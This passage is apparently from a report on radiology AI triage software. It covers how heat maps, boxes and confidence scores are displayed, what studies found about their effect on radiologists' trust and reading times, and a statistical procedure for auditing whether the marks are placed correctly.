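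The study recommends immediately showing the name, location, urgency and uncertainty of a critical finding such as a collapsed lung. On an X-ray, this conflicts only slightly with looking at the unmarked image first. The worklist has already named the finding, and radiologists in a Korean study described below took about 13 to 15 seconds per X-ray, so a first look delays the overlay by seconds. The conflict is greater on a CT scan with hundreds of slices, where the image viewer could offer a button that jumps to the suspicious slice without marking it.

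A single key should hide everything that comes from the AI, including the names of findings and their scores, because a label such as "nodule, high confidence" would still prompt the radiologist after the box is removed. Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*, built such a switch into a viewer for lung CTs. The viewer showed the AI's results only after the radiologist had recorded a first assessment.

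The best format depends on the finding. A Danish radiologist in Zając and colleagues' study preferred a box for a fracture, because a heat map was too blurry, but preferred a heat map for an extensive collapsed lung. *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* (2026) reports that doctors found the heat map useful for locating single abnormalities. Zając and colleagues would let users choose the format, but the department could also set a default for each finding, which saves clicks and makes the displays easier to audit.

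The confidence value needs a clear label. One Thai developer warned that a high confidence score does not guarantee that the heat map is in the right place. If "0.60" appears next to a box, a radiologist may take it as the probability that the box is correct. The label "Probability of collapsed lung anywhere in the image: 0.60" is longer but harder to misread.

Senior radiologists in Zając and colleagues' study saw little value in marks on obvious findings. One suggested that the software should check the draft report and alert the radiologist only if the report left out something the software had detected. This would keep the first reading independent and reduce the number of marks to check. It could also catch true flags that a radiologist had dismissed. Zając and colleagues didn't build or test this function, and its alerts would come too late to affect the order of the worklist.

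### Training readers on the errors

A short tutorial can teach readers what the marks mean. Ewals and colleagues gave 20 radiologists at seven Dutch centres a tutorial built around three scans, which illustrated obvious cancers, false marks and missed nodules. Half of the radiologists also answered questions about the software. Understanding of the software improved significantly in both groups.

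The radiologists then read seven scans, first alone and then with the software's advice. Half also saw a list of each nodule's features, such as its diameter and the shape of its edge, to explain why the software considered it malignant or benign. Trust in the software fell significantly in this group. Ewals and colleagues suggest that the listed features did not always support the estimated risk of cancer.

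A fall in trust may have been appropriate, because when the software called a nodule malignant, its stated chance of being right was 25% to 38%. But the features came from two expert radiologists, not from the model, so the study doesn't show how readers would react to a genuine explanation. The groups also did not differ significantly in how often they changed their assessments.

A department could make its own tutorial from local cases. The Thai radiologists said that nipple shadows, heart monitor leads and bones repeatedly caused false alarms, and an audit of any product will soon produce a similar list.

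### What surveys can and cannot establish

Clinicians say they want explanations. Ward's *How do clinicians perceive use of AI to triage brain MRI?* reports a survey of 133 radiologists and neurologists at 34 British centres in early 2024. The survey found that 71% preferred AI triage of brain MRI scans to the current system, and 82% thought it important for the software to give its reasoning. Half said more information about the model would make their earlier answers more positive.

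It's unclear from the survey how much of this was due to saliency maps. According to Health Imaging's *Clinicians want AI to show its work*, respondents received the maps together with information about the model's performance and training data. Also, 61% had never used AI tools in their medical practice, so most were judging them without that experience.

*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real use. Ten nuclear medicine radiologists used a simulated AI system to help judge how far lung cancers had spread. They were more willing to adopt the system with any of the three kinds of explanation than without one. They also saw a trade-off between an explanation's depth and its ease of use.

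For *Artificial Intelligence user interface preferences in radiology*, Gill, Rainey and colleagues (2025) searched four databases and found only six relevant papers, none reporting more than 17 participants. Some readers liked detailed displays with heat maps, while others wanted simple ones. In one of the six, heat maps lengthened reporting time by 33%. *Expert Perspectives* appears to cite the same result as 14 extra seconds and adds that it was not statistically significant.

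None of the interviews or surveys measured whether an explanation led to better readings. Participants in the Thai interviews had no common example on screen, so two people who praised "the heat map" may have had different displays in mind. Willingness to adopt a display doesn't show that it helps, because the reader experiments found that people often prefer one that doesn't help them. Departments can rely on interviews and surveys when placing buttons and labels, where a mistake is easy to correct, but they should decide whether to show the mark at all by measuring its effect on readings.

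### Four months of chest X-rays in a Korean hospital

*The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* (Shin, Han and colleagues, 2023) did measure daily work, following 11 radiologists at a general hospital in South Korea from September to December 2021. The hospital had used a commercial program on every chest X-ray for more than a year. The program looks for eight findings and draws contour lines around any that score at least 15 out of 100. Radiologists scroll down from the original X-ray to see the marked copy. A column in the worklist shows the highest score for each case.

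The researchers hid both the marks and the column in September and November and showed them in October and December. The archive recorded the time from opening each X-ray to completing the report. The analysis covers 18,680 X-rays, and the table gives estimated average times.

| X-rays | AI hidden | AI shown |
|---|---|---|
| All | 14.8 seconds | 13.3 seconds |
| Score below 15, no mark | 13.1 seconds | 10.8 seconds |
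| Score of 15 or more, marked | 18.4 seconds | 18.6 seconds |

The overall saving was 1.5 seconds per X-ray, or two and a half minutes per 100. All of it came from unmarked X-rays. On marked X-rays, the difference of 0.2 seconds could easily be due to chance.

X-rays with higher scores took longer to read even when the radiologists couldn't see the scores, presumably because there was more to report. But each additional 10 points added about 0.9 seconds with the AI results shown, compared with 0.6 seconds with them hidden. For the nodule score alone, the figures were 1.7 and 1.0 seconds. Shin and colleagues think radiologists spent the additional time judging whether the AI was right and describing what it had marked.

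Radiologists read unmarked X-rays about two seconds faster, but this may not be an improvement. If the software missed something on one of these X-rays, nothing prompts the radiologist to find it. The faster reading may reflect justified confidence or less careful searching, and the study can't show which because it did not measure accuracy.

The mix of cases also differed between the two periods. Marked X-rays made up 44.5% of the total when the AI was hidden and 37.4% when it was shown. Shin and colleagues suspect that radiologists used the score column to pick easier X-rays. If so, they used a score meant to draw attention to suspicious X-rays to find the ones least likely to need them. The researchers did not check this, and radiologists outside the study could also have changed the mix by picking the easy cases first. A department that displays a score should log the order in which people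 open cases, or have the worklist open the next case automatically.

The analysis left out 2,472 readings that took more than 51 seconds, about 12% of the total. Many were probably interruptions, but some may have been difficult X-rays where checking a mark took a long time.

### Time spent on false marks

Langlotz, who directs a Stanford centre for AI in medicine, said in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection and triage software can slow radiologists down in some ways, because they have to track down every detection and decide which are true.

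Del Gaizo's survey suggests that many radiologists experience it this way. Of the 65 respondents, 34% agreed that the time spent on false alarms outweighed the benefits, and only 11% said that the software had shortened their reading time. Fewer than one in five found false alarms rare enough to be acceptable. The most common complaints in the comments were that the software had mistaken calcifications and image artefacts for blood. Neuroradiologists were more critical, and 52% of them said that the false alarms outweighed the benefits, compared with 24% of other respondents (p = 0.03).

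Half of the 65 radiologists surveyed said they trusted the software when it agreed with them, but only two trusted it when it didn't. So a flag that contradicts their reading will have little effect unless the mark leads them to something they can see for themselves. Several respondents asked for more precise marks.

These are opinions from one practice about one product, and nobody timed the readings. The Korean measurements showed no significant delay on marked X-rays, but that result may not apply here, because a head CT has many more images to search and the Korean radiologists were free to ignore the marks.

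False alarms can also cancel out the time triage was supposed to save. The primary care doctors found that their software tended to mark normal X-rays as abnormal, because its threshold favoured sensitivity. They were happy to discharge patients sooner when the software marked an X-ray as normal, but some preferred to wait for the radiologist's report when it marked one as abnormal.

### An audit procedure

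An audit should tell the department whether the marks are in the right place and what radiologists do with them. It can follow these steps:

1. **Draw the sample.** Take flagged and unflagged cases at random. Add every unflagged case whose final report describes a finding that the software is supposed to detect.
2. **Review without the software.** A radiologist who hasn't seen the AI's output decides whether the finding is present and outlines it.
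3. **Compare the mark.** The reviewer then opens the mark and records where it fell.
4. **Log dismissed flags.** The viewer records each flag that the reading radiologist rejected and, if possible, the reason. A second radiologist rereads a random sample of these scans.
5. **Extract the times.** The archive supplies the time from the end of the scan to the first opening, and from there to the report.
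6. **Repeat.** Run the audit again after every software update and whenever the hospital changes its scanners or its mix of patients.

The reviewer needs fixed categories for the third step, because "roughly right" will mean different things to different people.

| Is the finding present? | Categories for the mark |
|---|---|
| Yes | On the finding; covers the finding and much normal tissue; somewhere else; no mark |
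| No | On a recognisable look-alike, such as a calcification; on nothing recognisable |

The lower row matters because radiologists can quickly dismiss a false mark on an obvious calcification, but keep looking for an abnormality when the mark is on normal-looking brain.

The fourth step checks for true flags that a radiologist rejected, the most dangerous effect of a poor mark. At Geisinger, four apparent false alarms were probably real haemorrhages. The second reader should not know that the software flagged the scan or that the first radiologist rejected the flag.

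A feedback button can supply much of the log. *Expert Perspectives* proposes three choices, "Agree", "Uncertain" and "Disagree", with an optional comment. The Thai radiologists wanted such a button because they kept seeing the same obvious errors. But voluntary feedback can't replace the random sample, because people can't report a finding that both they and the software missed.

*High-fidelity detection, subtyping, and localization of five skin neoplasms* (Requa, Godard and colleagues, 2022) describes a viewer for skin samples that shows pathologists the AI's classification with an overlay. The system compares their feedback with the prediction and uses the results as training data. Feedback given after seeing the prediction may repeat its mistakes, as with boxes that software has already drawn, so an audit should separate it from verdicts given before seeing the prediction.

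The audit should report waiting times separately for true flags, false flags and missed cases, and for working hours and nights. The overall average could improve while patients whose findings the software missed wait longer, as happened in the Hamburg simulation. The audit should also report the longest waits alongside the medians.

### How many cases to review

The number of cases depends on how precise the answer has to be. For a simple random sample, the usual formula is:

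n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here n is the number of cases, p is the expected rate, d is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence. If the department expects 20% of marks to be misplaced and wants to know the rate to within 5 percentage points, then n = 3.84 × 0.20 × 0.80 / 0.0025, or about 246 flagged cases.

Those 246 cases must all contain the finding, because a false alarm has no correct place for a mark. If few flags are correct, the department has to collect many more flagged cases to reach 246. The table uses the two rates of correct flags from earlier examples, 15.5% for a rare condition and about 61% for pulmonary embolism in Chicago.

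| True flags reviewed | Margin of error | Flags to collect if 15.5% are right | Flags to collect if 61% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11 points | about 320 | about 80 |
| 100 | 8 points | about 650 | about 160 |
| 246 | 5 points | about 1,590 | about 400 |

The reviewer can find most of the true flags from the final reports, without rereading all 1,590 scans. A small department could start with 50 true flags, which is enough to detect if half of the marks are in the wrong place but not to tell whether 15% or 25% are.

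Missed cases need a different approach because they are rare. In the example of 1,000 scans, the software left 884 unflagged, and two of these showed the condition. A random sample of 300 unflagged scans has a 44% chance of containing neither. If the sample contains neither, we can be 95% confident that the rate of the condition among unflagged scans is below about 1%. But 1% of 884 is almost nine missed patients, and with 18 correctly flagged, the software's sensitivity could be as low as 67%.

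A random sample with no misses therefore provides little reassurance. Searching all the final reports finds the software's misses much more efficiently, but only those that a radiologist caught. The random sample is still needed to find abnormalities that both the software and the radiologist overlooked.

Updates raise a similar problem. If the department reviews 246 true flags before an update and another 246 afterwards, a rise from 20% to 25% in misplaced marks could easily be chance. The difference has to reach seven or eight percentage points to be statistically significant. Running both versions on the same stored cases is more sensitive, because every change then comes from the software. It can also reveal that many individual marks have moved even though the overall rate is unchanged. The department should do this before the new version goes live, and add recent cases to the stored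 set so that it reflects current patients and scanners.

### Comparing results with other hospitals

A registry can show whether a problem is local. The American College of Radiology runs one called Assess-AI, which it describes as the first large-scale quality registry for monitoring AI performance. The college also recognises practices that introduce AI safely, through a programme called ARCH-AI, and plans to accredit practices for their use of AI, as it already does for imaging equipment.

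If a much smaller share of the software's flags is correct at one hospital than elsewhere with the same product, the cause may be the hospital's scanners, its patients or a wrong setting. The college wants registries to break results down by patient type and technical factors, which would help to find the cause. Its proposals concern the general performance of products and don't mention the position of marks, so a department would probably still have to audit that itself.

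The college also warns that small practices may lack the means to check their software. Several small hospitals with the same product could pool their true flags and reach 246 much sooner. They should still report each site separately, since a good average could hide one site with a badly adjusted scanner.

### When to hide or replace an explanation

None of the works described here sets a limit for misplaced marks, so the department has to choose one before it sees the results. It could base the limit on how many patients the software misses. In the example of 1,000 scans, the software flags 18 patients correctly and misses two. If radiologists looked only where the mark was, misplaced marks in 2 of the 18 true flags, or 11%, would put as many patients at risk as the misses do. This is a cautious limit because good radiologists look beyond the mark.

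Suppose the audit finds 49 misplaced marks in 246 true flags, a rate of 20% with a margin from 15% to 25%. The whole range is above 11%, so the department should hide the marks. If the range included 11%, the department should collect more cases before deciding.

| Audit result | Response |
|---|---|
| Marks miss the finding more often than the limit allows | Hide the mark and keep the flag with the name of the finding |
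| Marks are accurate for one finding but not another | Hide them only for the finding that fails |
| Radiologists reject more true flags when the mark is visible than when it is hidden | Hide the mark and check whether rejections fall |
| Radiologists overlook more unmarked findings when marks are on | Show marks only after the radiologist has recorded a first opinion |
| Erasing the marked area barely changes the priority score | Stop presenting the mark as the reason, and label it "possible location" if it is accurate |
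| Checking marks takes longer and finds nothing more | Show marks only on request |
| The reason line names the wrong finding or urgency class | Correct the rule, and show only the flag until then |
| An update moves many marks on the stored cases | Keep marks hidden until a new sample passes |

The third, fourth and sixth rows need a comparison between cases read with the marks shown and cases read with them hidden. The simplest way to get one is to hide the marks for a random selection of cases, which avoids the differences between months that complicated the Korean study. If a department can't do this and clinicians reject more true flags after an update, that is still a reason to hide the marks while it investigates.

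A department can hide a mark and still keep the reordering. The flag may be accurate even if the mark is not, and switching off the reordering would then deprive patients of an earlier reading for no reason. If the audit finds that the new order delays urgent patients, better marks will not help them, and the department should go back to order of arrival until the manufacturer has corrected the software.
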